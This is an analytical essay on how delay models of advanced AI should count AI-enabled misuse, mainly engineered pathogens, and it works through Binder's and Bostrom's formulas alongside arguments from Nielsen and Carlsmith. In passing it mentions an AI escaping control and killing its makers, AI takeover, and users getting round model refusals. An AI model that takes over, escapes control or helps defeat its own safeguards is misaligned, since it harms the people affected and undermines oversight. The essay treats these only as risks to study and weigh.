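# Counting AI-enabled misuse as AI risk or as background risk in models of delaying AI

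## How delay models divide risk between AI and everything else

Delay models are simplified mathematical models of when to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that far surpass people in most fields. Building such systems later is safer because researchers get more time to work on the dangers, but waiting leaves the world exposed in the meantime to other threats, some of which advanced AI might have removed. A delay model weighs these two effects to produce a recommended delay, or a level of risk below which further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

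Models of delaying AI in effect divide risk into AI risk and background risk, which covers everything else that might go wrong during the delay. An AI system that escapes human control and kills its makers is an AI risk, while an asteroid strike is a background risk. AI-enabled misuse is harder to classify. It is catastrophic harm that people deliberately cause with AI's help, chiefly through biological or cyber attacks. Suppose a small group uses an AI system to make a pathogen and releases it two years before any AI could have stopped the outbreak. The group would have failed without AI, so the deaths seem to belong under AI risk. But they also happened during the delay, and a stronger AI two years earlier would have prevented them, so they seem to belong just as much under background risk.

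The choice of column matters because a larger danger from AI is normally a reason to wait longer while researchers reduce it, whereas a larger danger from everything else is a reason to hurry. Two analysts who put the attack in different columns could agree on every fact about the pathogen, including how likely the attack was, and still recommend delays that differ by years.

### Transition risk and background hazard

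The two columns follow the distinction between state risks and step risks that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines it, comes with being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020).

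In a delay model, the transition risk is the one-off chance that building or deploying advanced AI itself ends in catastrophe. The background hazard is the yearly chance of catastrophe that people face while nobody has yet deployed it. (Some models use the yearly chance of death from any cause instead, which is a far bigger number.)

Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about *The Precipice*, said humanity should deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage its way through transition risks as sustainably as possible. That is a fair first approximation, but according to a more careful account on the EA Forum, a transition risk creates no presumption for or against postponing the transition. Postponement helps only if something useful happens in the extra time, and for AI the hope is that research will make the systems safer.

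Bostrom judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low compared with the step risk from AI, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*. McAleese (2022) quantified the comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss), and that each year of safety research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. For the background risks, he used Ord's estimates of about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change, and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks together. These add up to roughly 0.003% a year, so on his figures a year of delay removes some 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese called his two guesses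 about AI very uncertain, but the yearly reduction would have to be about 300 times smaller than he guessed to cancel out the benefit of delay.

That sum leaves out engineered pandemics. Ord put their risk at about 1 in 30 for the century, and McAleese classed them as a step risk from a technology other than AI, alongside other dangers that people might create. Together these came to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and McAleese no longer found a clear answer about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. The classification matters because a 1 in 30 risk, spread evenly over a hundred years, is about 0.03% a year, which is ten times the total McAleese had counted as state risk. This comparison does not yet consider whether AI might help people engineer a pandemic.

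### Binder's model and its optimum

A model that Binder published in 2021 gives the clearest view of what each column does. It has three ingredients, and its only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity ends up with a good outcome. It counts all good outcomes as equally good and gives no weight to what happens along the way.

Start with survival. Let d be the background hazard, here a constant chance of catastrophe per year. The chance of getting through a short stretch of time Δt is then 1 − d·Δt, and multiplying many such stretches together gives the chance of surviving to time t:

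S(t) = e^(−dt)

With d at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 97% chance of surviving a thirty-year wait.

Next comes the transition risk x, the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe if someone deploys it at time t. Safety research reduces it at a proportional rate r, from a starting value x₀:

x(t) = x₀·e^(−rt)

At a rate of 10% a year, each year removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so the early years reduce risk much more than the later ones.

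A good outcome requires both that humanity survives until deployment and that the deployment goes well. If it does go well, the model treats the danger as over. So the chance of a good outcome from deploying at time t is the product:

P(t) = S(t)·(1 − x(t))

Now consider waiting slightly longer. The chance of surviving until deployment shrinks at the proportional rate d. The chance that deployment goes well, 1 − x, grows by r·x per year, which as a proportion of its present size is r·x/(1 − x). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and the best moment to deploy comes when the two are equal:

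r·x/(1 − x) = d

Solving for x gives the transition risk worth accepting:

x* = d/(d + r)

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper with its own delay model, Bostrom (2026) describes Binder's optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Safety improvement here means growth in the chance of success, 1 − x. Its proportional rate falls as x gets small, even though r is constant, so the condition is not the same as r = d.

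If d is 0.1% and r is 10% a year, x* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. When the transition risk is 20%, further research raises the chance of success at a proportional rate of 2.5% a year, which is twenty-five times the 0.1% lost each year by waiting. The gain falls to about 0.5% a year when the risk is 5%, and to about 0.1% a year when the risk is 1%, just enough to offset the loss from waiting.

A higher d favours earlier deployment because it makes each year of waiting more dangerous without increasing the benefit of that year. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile sooner, while x is still fairly high. A more dangerous world justifies accepting more risk from AI because the alternative to deployment is another year in that world. If d stays constant and above zero, waiting forever also makes no sense, since the chance of surviving the wait eventually falls towards zero.

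The starting risk x₀ does not affect x*, only how long the risk takes to fall to x*, which is (1/r)·ln(x₀/x*) years. The table applies the formulas to a starting risk of 20% that falls at 10% a year.

| Background hazard d, per year | Transition risk worth accepting, x* | Wait before deployment | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 23 years | 94% |
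| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80% |

Raising d by 0.1 percentage points a year, the only change between the first and second rows, shortens the wait by seven years. Raising the starting transition risk from 20% to 30%, with d back at 0.1%, by contrast lengthens it by about four years. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. But the wait is sensitive to d, and an analyst has to settle d before knowing where to count the pathogen.

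### Two assumptions that AI-enabled misuse breaks

In Binder's model, d does not depend on AI. Wars and natural pandemics occur at the same rate whatever AI developers do, and the only choice is how long to remain exposed to them. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids but not for the group with the pathogen, whose chance of success depends on which AI systems it can get. If those systems are already in circulation, d is higher than it would be without AI, and stays higher during any delay. If the group needs a system that doesn't exist yet, the decision about delay may change d. In that case the derivation above no longer holds as it stands, because it compared the benefit of another year with a risk that the decision could not affect.

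The other assumption is that AI changes the risk only at the moment of deployment. In the model, AI has no effect on risk before then, and no risk remains after a successful deployment. Bostrom concedes in his 2026 paper that superintelligence might arrive through a continuous process of incremental advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but he expects the structure of the argument to carry over. It may well do so for the danger that a system turns on its makers, which could still be concentrated around the most capable systems. Misuse is harder to fit into the model, because the AI in the pathogen case could be an ordinary commercial product, released years before anything that counts as advanced AI in a delay model. The catastrophe would then result from deploying AI but happen before "deployment" in the model's sense.

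Lists of separate risks have a similar problem. In his interview with Fitch, Ord named engineered pandemics and unaligned AI (AI whose goals diverge from people's) as two different dangers of the coming century. He also said that dividing risks this way leaves out risk factors, which are conditions that may not threaten humanity's future by themselves but raise the total risk. His main example was war between great powers, and he suggested that ruling it out might remove about a tenth of the century's existential risk. He gave mass unemployment caused by AI as another possible risk factor. So Ord allowed that AI might increase the other risks on the list as well as being a risk itself. A system that helps someone build a pathogen would do this by raising the risk of an engineered pandemic.

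### Terms for describing misuse during a delay

The concept of uplift makes it possible to describe these cases without first deciding whether they count as AI risk or background risk. Uplift is how much AI increases the chance or scale of an attack, compared with the same world without that AI. If a group would have had a 1% chance of producing its pathogen unaided and has a 3% chance with an AI system, the uplift is two percentage points. The remaining percentage point is part of the background hazard on anybody's view, because the group would have had that chance without AI.

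Existing uplift comes from AI capability that is already available, and a delay does not withdraw it. The clearest example is an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter, and nobody can recall, because its developer has published the trained parameters. Further uplift would come only from AI advances that a delay might postpone. Whether a delay could have helped the pathogen group's victims therefore depends largely on which kind of uplift the group relied on.

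Protective capability is AI, or defences built with AI, strong enough to substantially reduce the background hazard. In Binder's model it arrives all at once, when advanced AI is successfully deployed. In reality it could arrive earlier and in stages, for instance as better outbreak detection or faster vaccine design. The exposure window is the time between the start of dangerous uplift and the arrival of protective capability. In the pathogen case the window lasts at least two years, and longer if the AI system could have helped an attacker before the group used it.

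"Delay" can mean a pause or a slowdown. A pause holds frontier capability (that of the most advanced systems) at one level for a time, after which progress resumes. A slowdown stretches the whole path of progress, so at half speed, advances that would have taken five years take ten. Binder's formulas don't distinguish the two, because in them the only thing about AI that matters before deployment is how safe it would be to deploy. But once weaker systems can help both attackers and defenders, it matters which capabilities the world has during the wait, and these can differ between a two-year pause and a slowdown that delays advanced AI by two years.

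The accounting boundary is the rule an analyst uses to assign a catastrophe to AI risk or to background hazard. Anyone using Binder's model needs this rule before assigning values to d or x. The boundary is obvious for asteroids and rogue AI, but it has to be stated explicitly for the pathogen.

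## The case for counting AI-enabled misuse as a danger of waiting

On one view, the deaths in the pathogen case count as harm from the delay, even though the attackers used AI. The danger lasts as long as the wait and ends when somebody successfully deploys a system that can protect people. The same is true of the risk of an asteroid strike that advanced AI could prevent, which people readily call a background risk.

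Bostrom's 2026 working paper contains the strongest version of this view, although only a small part of it covers misuse. The paper is mainly about ordinary deaths, which limits how much the misuse argument can change its conclusion.

### Whose deaths the model counts

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting stance, which considers only the interests of people who already exist and not those of future generations, who may never be born if things go wrong. For people alive today, extinction is one way of dying among many. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure both. A year of waiting therefore has a large downside even if no catastrophe happens.

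Bostrom's assumptions make the loss from waiting very large. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, people would keep the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices were launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%. Bostrom warned in the comments on the paper that this doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, because the calculation leaves out who gains and who loses, and counts the thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first.

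Several commenters objected to the stance itself, and one called it sociopathic as a basis for public decisions. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out separately. He had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it for future work.

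The fuller version of the model has two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is technically ready to deploy; the paper draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence. Phase 2 is a pause that developers or governments choose to make before deploying it at scale. Safety research goes faster at the start of Phase 2 because researchers can test the real system instead of its precursors. In the paper's scenarios, the transition risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. Most of the benefit of a pause therefore comes early, and Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

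### Rising mortality during a pause

The model at first holds ordinary mortality constant until launch. Bostrom then considers what happens if it changes around the time AGI becomes available. Specialised AI systems might spread the ability to make new and deadlier bioweapons. They might also enable swarms of autonomous drones, destabilise politics, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. Near-AGI systems might also produce medical breakthroughs, but new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He concludes that a sudden change in mortality at that point is more likely to be for the worse.

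This is a reason to keep the pause short, and Bostrom applies it once near-AGI systems start to have dangerous applications, which may happen before AGI arrives. The exposure window opens at that point, and in his model only a successful launch of AGI closes it.

He shows the size of the effect by doubling annual mortality at the start of Phase 2, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20. The table compares the optimal pause with and without the doubling in two of his eight scenarios, both with 5% progress a year in the later part of the pause. The starting risk is the chance of catastrophe if AGI were launched today. In the five-year scenario, research reduces this risk by 5% a year before the pause begins.

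| Starting risk | AGI available now, constant mortality | AGI available now, doubled mortality | AGI in five years, constant mortality | AGI in five years, doubled mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | none |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
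| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |

These results discount future years by 3% a year and count a year of life after AGI as twice as good as a year now. They also assume that extra years become less valuable as people get more of them.

Bostrom calls the effect of the doubling fairly modest, and says that a greater rise in danger would have a greater effect. The effect is modest partly because safety progress slows abruptly at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, so many of the optimal pauses end at those points. With a starting risk of 50%, for example, the optimal pause ends at 1.3 years at either the higher or the lower mortality, because research removes risk at 25% a year until then and at only 5% a year afterwards.

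He also says that a pause could backfire by keeping the world exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. This is right about the help that existing AI gives attackers, because each additional year of a pause brings another year's chance of an attack. Such an attack is then a danger of waiting in the same sense as a natural pandemic.

A pause can prevent the deaths that further uplift would cause, at least for a time, so those deaths don't count against pausing. How much uplift a pause can still prevent depends on when it starts. Bostrom favours pausing once AGI is available, and by then near-AGI systems that help attackers may already be in wide use. A pause that started today would come before those systems. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep a late pause short, but a much weaker reason to avoid an early one.

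### How much misuse deaths change the optimal delay

The simplest version of the model has no phases or discounting, and it gives a formula that shows how much misuse matters. Let m₀ be yearly mortality before AGI and m₁ yearly mortality after a successful launch. The transition risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are then:

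E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − p₀·e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the life expectancy of 1/m₁ that follows success. Setting the derivative to zero gives the transition risk worth accepting at launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

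This is almost the same as Binder's d/(d + r), with mortality from all causes in place of the yearly chance of catastrophe. The m₁ is there because people would still die occasionally after a successful launch, so AGI removes only the difference between the two rates. The optimal delay is the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to p*, which Bostrom gives in an appendix as:

t* = (1/r)·ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

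If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If the starting risk is 50% and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1400, the bracketed term is about 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of 9.4 years. By then the transition risk has fallen to about 19%.

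We now add deaths from AI-enabled misuse to m₀, assuming they start immediately and stop when AGI is successfully deployed. The second column converts the rates into deaths for a world of eight billion people.

| Misuse deaths added per year | Approximate number of people | Optimal delay |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 9.4 years |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 9.3 years |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 9.1 years |
| 0.5% | 40 million | 8.0 years |
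| 1% | 80 million | 6.8 years |
| 2.5% (mortality doubles) | 200 million | 4.3 years |

Misuse that killed eight million people a year would be a catastrophe, yet it would shorten the optimal delay by less than four months. To halve the delay, misuse would have to kill about 200 million people a year, more than three times as many as now die from all causes. These death tolls can also be averages that include rare attacks. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills everyone adds 0.1% to the average person's annual risk of death, the same as eight million certain deaths a year. So does a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that kills a tenth of the population.

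Counting misuse as transition risk also makes little difference. Over a delay of about ten years, a misuse risk of 0.1% a year adds up to roughly one percentage point. An analyst would therefore leave m₀ unchanged and raise p₀ from 50% to 51%, which gives a delay of 9.6 years instead of 9.1.

In Binder's model, by contrast, raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.2% a year shortened the wait by seven years. The effects differ so much because Binder counted only catastrophes, and the extra 0.1 percentage points doubled that hazard. Bostrom starts from ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year, which the same addition raises by only a twenty-fifth.

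That 2.5% probably makes misuse look less important than it is. It comes from assuming 40 years of remaining life and an equal chance of death in every year. But most deaths among people now alive are decades away, and 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If m₀ were 0.8%, the optimal delay would be about 19 years, and misuse deaths of 0.1% a year would shorten it by about 14 months. A constant 0.8% would imply an average of 125 more years of life, which is too optimistic, so the true effect is probably between four and 14 months.

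The ethical stance matters more than any of these corrections. One commenter on Bostrom's paper reran the simple model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress a year, the selfishly optimal delay was eight months. Accepting the sacrifice extended the delay to 11 years and still left people with an expected 1,008 years of life. A reader who gives future generations even modest weight therefore can't directly adopt the short delays, or the small effect of misuse, from the person-affecting version of the model.

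### Whether speeding up brings the danger forward

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker bring forward the date at which AGI becomes available by shortening Phase 1, which is often the best choice in the results. If AGI is five years away by default, safety research removes 5% of the risk each year before then, and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 and pause for 1.3 years. The launch then happens 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have been available. If AGI is 20 years away by default, the launch comes 18.7 years early. But at a starting risk of 80% with AGI five years away, there is no reason to speed up, and the best pause is 2.2 years.

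Speeding up would also bring dangerous uplift sooner, but these results don't include that harm. In the appendix behind them, Bostrom uses a constant mortality rate until launch. In a separate appendix he lets mortality change at the start of Phase 2, but he appears to keep the length of Phase 1 fixed. The paper never combines acceleration with changing mortality, so in its models acceleration doesn't affect when the world becomes more dangerous.

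His figures allow a rough estimate of the missing harm. Suppose AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and mortality doubles as soon as AGI becomes available. The optimal pause on the default path is 3.6 months. Someone who skips Phase 1 starts the pause with five fewer years of safety research, so the optimal pause grows to 6.6 months. Misuse would kill about 0.6% of the population during the extra three months, and the risk at launch would be about 13% instead of 11%. But skipping Phase 1 avoids five years of ordinary deaths, about 12% of the population at the model's rate of 2.5% a year, so acceleration is still better with misuse included.

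The advantage comes almost entirely from preventing ordinary deaths. If only catastrophes count, and the background hazard without AI is 0.1% a year, skipping five years avoids about half a percentage point of risk but adds two points to the risk at launch, before counting any misuse. On those figures, someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a strong reason to speed up Phase 1 whether or not anyone misuses AI, but there is no such reason for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival.

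The estimate also assumes the exposure window starts only when AGI is available. If weaker systems help attackers earlier, faster AI progress brings forward both that help and the protection AGI might offer. Some defences, such as vaccine stockpiles, take years to build however fast AI improves, so faster progress would leave less time to prepare them.

### Whether more advanced AI would end the danger

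Counting misuse as a danger of waiting makes sense only if launching the AI would protect people from misuse. Bostrom's model assumes this protection, with a successful launch reducing mortality from all causes to 1 in 1,400 a year. He expects an aligned superintelligence to counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid war.

One commenter on the paper asked why anyone should expect more advanced AI to help more than it harms, and called the idea "blind faith", since nobody knows how to align or control a superintelligence. The model already covers part of this objection, because its transition risk is the chance that a superintelligence cannot be controlled, and Bostrom allows that risk to be as high as 99%. He claims only that the system would protect people if the launch succeeded.

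The objection is harder to answer for systems between today's AI and a successful superintelligence. These may help attackers well before they offer much protection, which fits Bostrom's own judgement that near-AGI systems are more likely to raise mortality than to lower it. Somewhat more advanced AI could therefore leave people worse off than they are now, even if far more advanced AI would make them safe. Hurrying is a good response to the danger only if progress continues until AI can protect people, and the period in between is short or mild enough to be worth going through.

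Another commenter argued that less general and less autonomous AI could bring ambitious benefits, so people need not build superintelligence to have hope of solving such problems. The same commenter feared that AI would spread destructive capabilities, and conceded that perhaps only a superintelligence could contain them. But if narrower systems could supply the defences, governments could deploy those systems while still holding back AGI. Misuse would then be a danger of waiting for better defences, and no longer a reason to hurry towards AGI.

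## The case for counting AI-enabled misuse as a danger of AI

On the opposite view, what caused the deaths in the pathogen case matters more than when they happened, so they count as a harm of AI progress that slower development might have avoided. Three recent arguments support some version of this view. They differ in how they connect the harm to AI, which affects how far each one supports delay.

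### Faster science as a source of danger

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) responds to people who want to build superintelligence quickly so that it can protect humanity from other causes of extinction, especially engineered pathogens. The essay accepts that a powerful enough system could provide this protection, but argues that AI would increase the danger first.

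The most obvious form of AI-enabled misuse is a chatbot helping an attacker. Users can get around a model's refusals, and even if the leading developer fixed this, at least one competitor would probably fail to. The essay treats this as a minor problem compared with AI speeding up biology in general, which would be dangerous even if every model refused every dangerous request. According to the essay, nobody in 2026 knows enough biology to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. But it seems impossible to advance the science without also learning the parts an attacker would need. The attacker could then use ordinary published research that AI had helped to produce.

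The essay estimates that without AI, humanity will probably acquire this knowledge within the next hundred years. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, the knowledge arrives by 2036 instead of 2126. Governments then have much less time to notice the danger and respond. Less time also passes between when leading scientists foresee a dangerous technology and when amateurs can build it.

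This counts as uplift, because an attacker in 2036 would have a better chance of success than in the same world without AI. It is hard to measure, however, because a trial that gives a chatbot to only some participants can detect direct help but not help that comes through published biology, which both groups can access.

The essay claims that AI raises the danger per year, but leaves open whether it raises the total risk over all time. It concedes that 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than 2126 without it, because AI scientists might be safer than human ones for the same amount of research.

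One commenter disputed the premise that the danger today is close to zero. They guessed that states have for decades been able to engineer a world-ending pathogen, and have not done so because no state with enough money wants the world to end. AI would then add to the danger mainly by giving this ability to smaller groups, some of which do want the world to end. Another comment gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to use chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s.

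If the commenter is right, AI still increases the danger, but one step in the essay becomes weaker. The essay sets aside whether attack or defence is easier, on the grounds that better knowledge raises the risk from zero either way. That shows only that there is some risk, while a delay model needs an estimate of how large the risk is, and this depends heavily on the quality of the defences.

### Dangerous knowledge from well-behaved AI

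The essay is mostly about the years before artificial superintelligence (ASI), but the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) makes a similar argument about ASI itself in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that people will want ASI because it can discover powerful truths, and that some of those truths will be dangerous. His historical example is quantum mechanics, which contributed to semiconductors and modern molecular biology but also to nuclear weapons. He thinks people could not have had the benefits without the weapons.

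Nielsen's main concern is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists working towards mirror life have publicly abandoned the research. Nielsen worries that ASI could quickly find recipes that people would otherwise take centuries to discover, or never discover at all.

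Aligning the ASI would not remove this danger. Developers could perhaps align a system to refuse to develop any technology that institutions can't handle, but Nielsen expects armed forces and open-source groups, among others, to want systems without such limits. He also thinks safeguards are easy to remove. In *Which Future?* (2026), he discusses Evo 2, an openly released biology model whose developers left out training data on viruses that infect animals and plants. Nielsen is nearly certain that others could undo this by training the model further. He adds that alignment research makes AI more useful to customers, which speeds up AI development and so leads to the dangerous discoveries sooner.

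Nielsen therefore treats an AI takeover as one example of a broader problem: people create destructive power faster than they can defend against it. He objects when people summarise him as worried about misuse instead of rogue AI, because he thinks the danger comes from the power itself, whoever or whatever wields it. A delay model based on this view would count catastrophes from both misuse and rogue AI as AI risk.

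But adding misuse to the transition risk causes a problem for Binder's formula, in which safety research reduces the whole of that risk at the same rate. If Nielsen is right, alignment research reduces the takeover risk and does little about misuse. Take the earlier example with a 30-year wait, and treat its 20% starting risk as takeover risk alone. Now add a five-point risk that someone uses the deployed system to cause a catastrophe. If research reduces this risk at the same rate as the takeover risk, the best wait grows to about 32 years. If research does not reduce it at all, the wait grows by only about six months. (It grows slightly because success is now less likely, so there is a little less to lose by waiting.)

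On Nielsen's account, delaying AI reduces misuse only to the extent that governments and others use the time to build defences in the outside world. He compares this work to fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Nobody can make a match that won't start dangerous fires, so the money went on measures such as safer materials, building codes and detection. Such work is slow and expensive, and he argues that markets supply too little of it when the harm falls on third parties.

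### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues more directly for slowing down. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026), he argues that restraining AI development would give researchers time to make advanced systems safe. He chooses not to focus on bioweapons, but guesses that counting them and other risks from AI would strengthen the case, for example because restraint could give people more time to prepare for biological catastrophes. He adds that the effect depends on the particular risk and the form of restraint.

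Carlsmith also counts the protection people would lose by waiting. He assumes that the background existential risk is 0.1% a year and that the average person's annual risk of death is 0.75%. He thinks Bostrom's figure of 2.5% is too high by enough to matter. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, delay would be worthwhile if each year of it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

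In this calculation, misuse counts against delay. Carlsmith thinks the risk of biological catastrophe may rise significantly as AI spreads dangerous capabilities, and that defences may not improve fast enough to compensate. This possible rise in background risk is his biggest doubt about restraining AI for several years, even in an ideal world where everyone cooperates. He still guesses that the early gains from alignment research would outweigh the added risk.

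Binder's model supports that guess, at least with the illustrative figures used earlier. With those figures, immediate deployment becomes the best choice only when background risk is 25 times Carlsmith's figure. A much smaller increase would still shorten the best delay by years, so misuse may greatly affect how long to wait without changing whether to wait.

Carlsmith mentions two further considerations that favour delay. First, if AI progress will increase background risk, that is a reason to pause earlier, before the more dangerous systems exist. Second, he would not be surprised if significant dangers remained in the years after safe superintelligence arrives. In that case, people lose less protection by waiting than they would in a model where a successful launch ends all risk.

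His essay treats biological misuse as both a reason for restraint and a drawback of it. These are compatible if the reason concerns further uplift and the drawback concerns uplift that already exists.

### Whether slowing AI reduces a danger that AI causes

Slowing AI would not necessarily reduce a danger that AI causes. Similarly, closing a factory that is entirely responsible for polluting a river won't remove the pollution already there.

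If the pathogen group relied on help from existing AI models, AI caused the deaths in any ordinary sense, but slowing the development of new models would not have prevented them.

If the group needed a model that did not exist yet, slowing AI would have postponed the attack. Whether it would have saved lives in the long run depends on what people did with the extra time. Better vaccines or stricter controls on laboratory supplies might have made the attack fail once the model arrived. If nobody had prepared, the same attack could have happened a few years later with the same result, although the victims would have gained those years.

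A pause would keep new AI systems from speeding up biology further, but researchers could still use existing systems, so dangerous knowledge would keep growing, only more slowly than if AI had continued to improve. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues against the claim that faster AI progress would make people safer from pathogens in the near term. The argument that AI speeds up science is a good reason to doubt that claim, but it is weaker evidence that a pause of any particular length would reduce the total danger.

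Carlsmith similarly warns that people who support restraint because of alignment should be wary of assuming that it helps with other risks in the same way. Time for technical research may differ from time for general preparation, and it may be harder to say when a society is prepared enough. Technical knowledge also rarely gets worse during a pause, whereas other conditions can. His example is the concentration of power, but biological defence may also get worse. One commenter on the 2026 biology essay argued that the United States is less able to handle a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, because trust in public health authorities has collapsed and governments have cut their budgets.

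### Whether defenders can act first

Some critics of the biology essay argued that AI need not increase the danger if defenders get access to it first. One commenter gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software. Attackers could exploit those flaws, but defenders could use the same model to fix them. The commenter argued that if the developer releases the model in stages, even a short head start would let defenders fix every flaw it can find before attackers get access.

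This objection is serious because it would mean a dangerous capability can appear without producing much uplift. It would also make the order of access more important than the pace of progress. A developer could release models in stages while progress continued at full speed, and a slowdown without staged release could still give attackers and defenders access at the same time.

The objection is less convincing for biology. Another commenter accepted that defenders should win in most of cybersecurity, but said nobody knows whether the same is true of pathogens, and that the evidence so far is not encouraging. Defenders might have to protect every living thing that an engineered organism could attack. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. Nielsen notes more generally that many defences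 require a coordinated response across society, which can only be as fast as the institutions involved.

Staged release also does little about the danger from faster science. It limits who can use a model, but not who can read the research others produce with it. To give defenders a head start, scientists would have to delay or restrict the publication of dangerous results as well. Any head start ends early if a competitor releases a similar model to everyone.

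### The comparison with the internet

The commenter who doubted that biology was as defensible as software also objected that the essay's reasoning would have supported a demand in 1995 that governments shut down the internet. The internet has made it easier for people to adopt extreme views, pursue an obsession without interruption, find others who share it, and obtain scientific papers and laboratory equipment. The commenter guessed that all this had at least quadrupled the risk that someone would maliciously engineer a dangerous pathogen. Since hardly anyone thinks governments should have shut the internet down, the commenter suspected that people who use this argument against AI are really worried about an AI takeover.

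Their motives do not affect whether the argument is sound, but the comparison is still fair. Many useful technologies help attackers to some extent, so anyone who wants to slow AI because it helps attackers has to show that the added danger outweighs the benefits of AI.

How much risk a quadrupling adds depends on the starting level. If the risk is one in a million a year, quadrupling it adds three in a million. If it is about 0.03% a year, as Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics implies, quadrupling it adds about 0.1 percentage points, which is as much as Carlsmith's entire background risk. So someone could consistently accept the internet in 1995 and worry about the same proportional increase from AI today.

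Pace may be another difference. SE Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that AI is roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. On that view, governments should manage it much like other sciences, without a long ban. Nielsen partly agrees, since he has considerable faith that people would deal with problems as they arose if nobody built ASI. But he worries that ASI might discover new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do, or faster still, which could be too fast for institutions to respond. If he is right, the internet is a poor guide to ASI, though it may still be a reasonable guide to AI systems that speed up research only modestly.

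### Steering AI towards defence

Another commenter agreed with most of the biology essay but objected to treating the choice as simply whether to accelerate AI. Developers could also choose which kinds of AI to build. For example, they could collect data and train models specifically for defence, and governments could use AI to watch for early signs of an attack or detect biological hazards as they appear. The commenter thought this could gain a lot of time, though probably not an unlimited amount. Government monitoring has its own dangers, which the commenter hoped to limit by restricting such systems to narrow, verifiable uses.

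Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity, reached a similar conclusion in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thought restricting access was useful but not enough by itself. He said the safeguards built into models were better than ever but probably wouldn't hold up in the long term. He was most optimistic about speeding up defensive technology, which he called the most robust and least explored option.

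The essay's main argument still limits what steering can achieve. Research into how the immune system recognises a virus, for instance, could help people design vaccines and also help an attacker evade them. But some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and early-warning systems that test sewage, need very little new knowledge of this kind. They would give an attacker hardly any help, and AI could make them cheaper or more effective. The case for steering is therefore stronger for these defences than for those that depend on a deeper understanding of pathogens.

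Defences of the first kind also fit the earlier suggestion that narrow AI could protect people while governments hold back AGI. Carlsmith likewise says that restraint can include steering AI development, and that narrower or less autonomous systems might in principle provide many of the same benefits as more dangerous ones. He expects this approach to require giving up more than some of its supporters hope.

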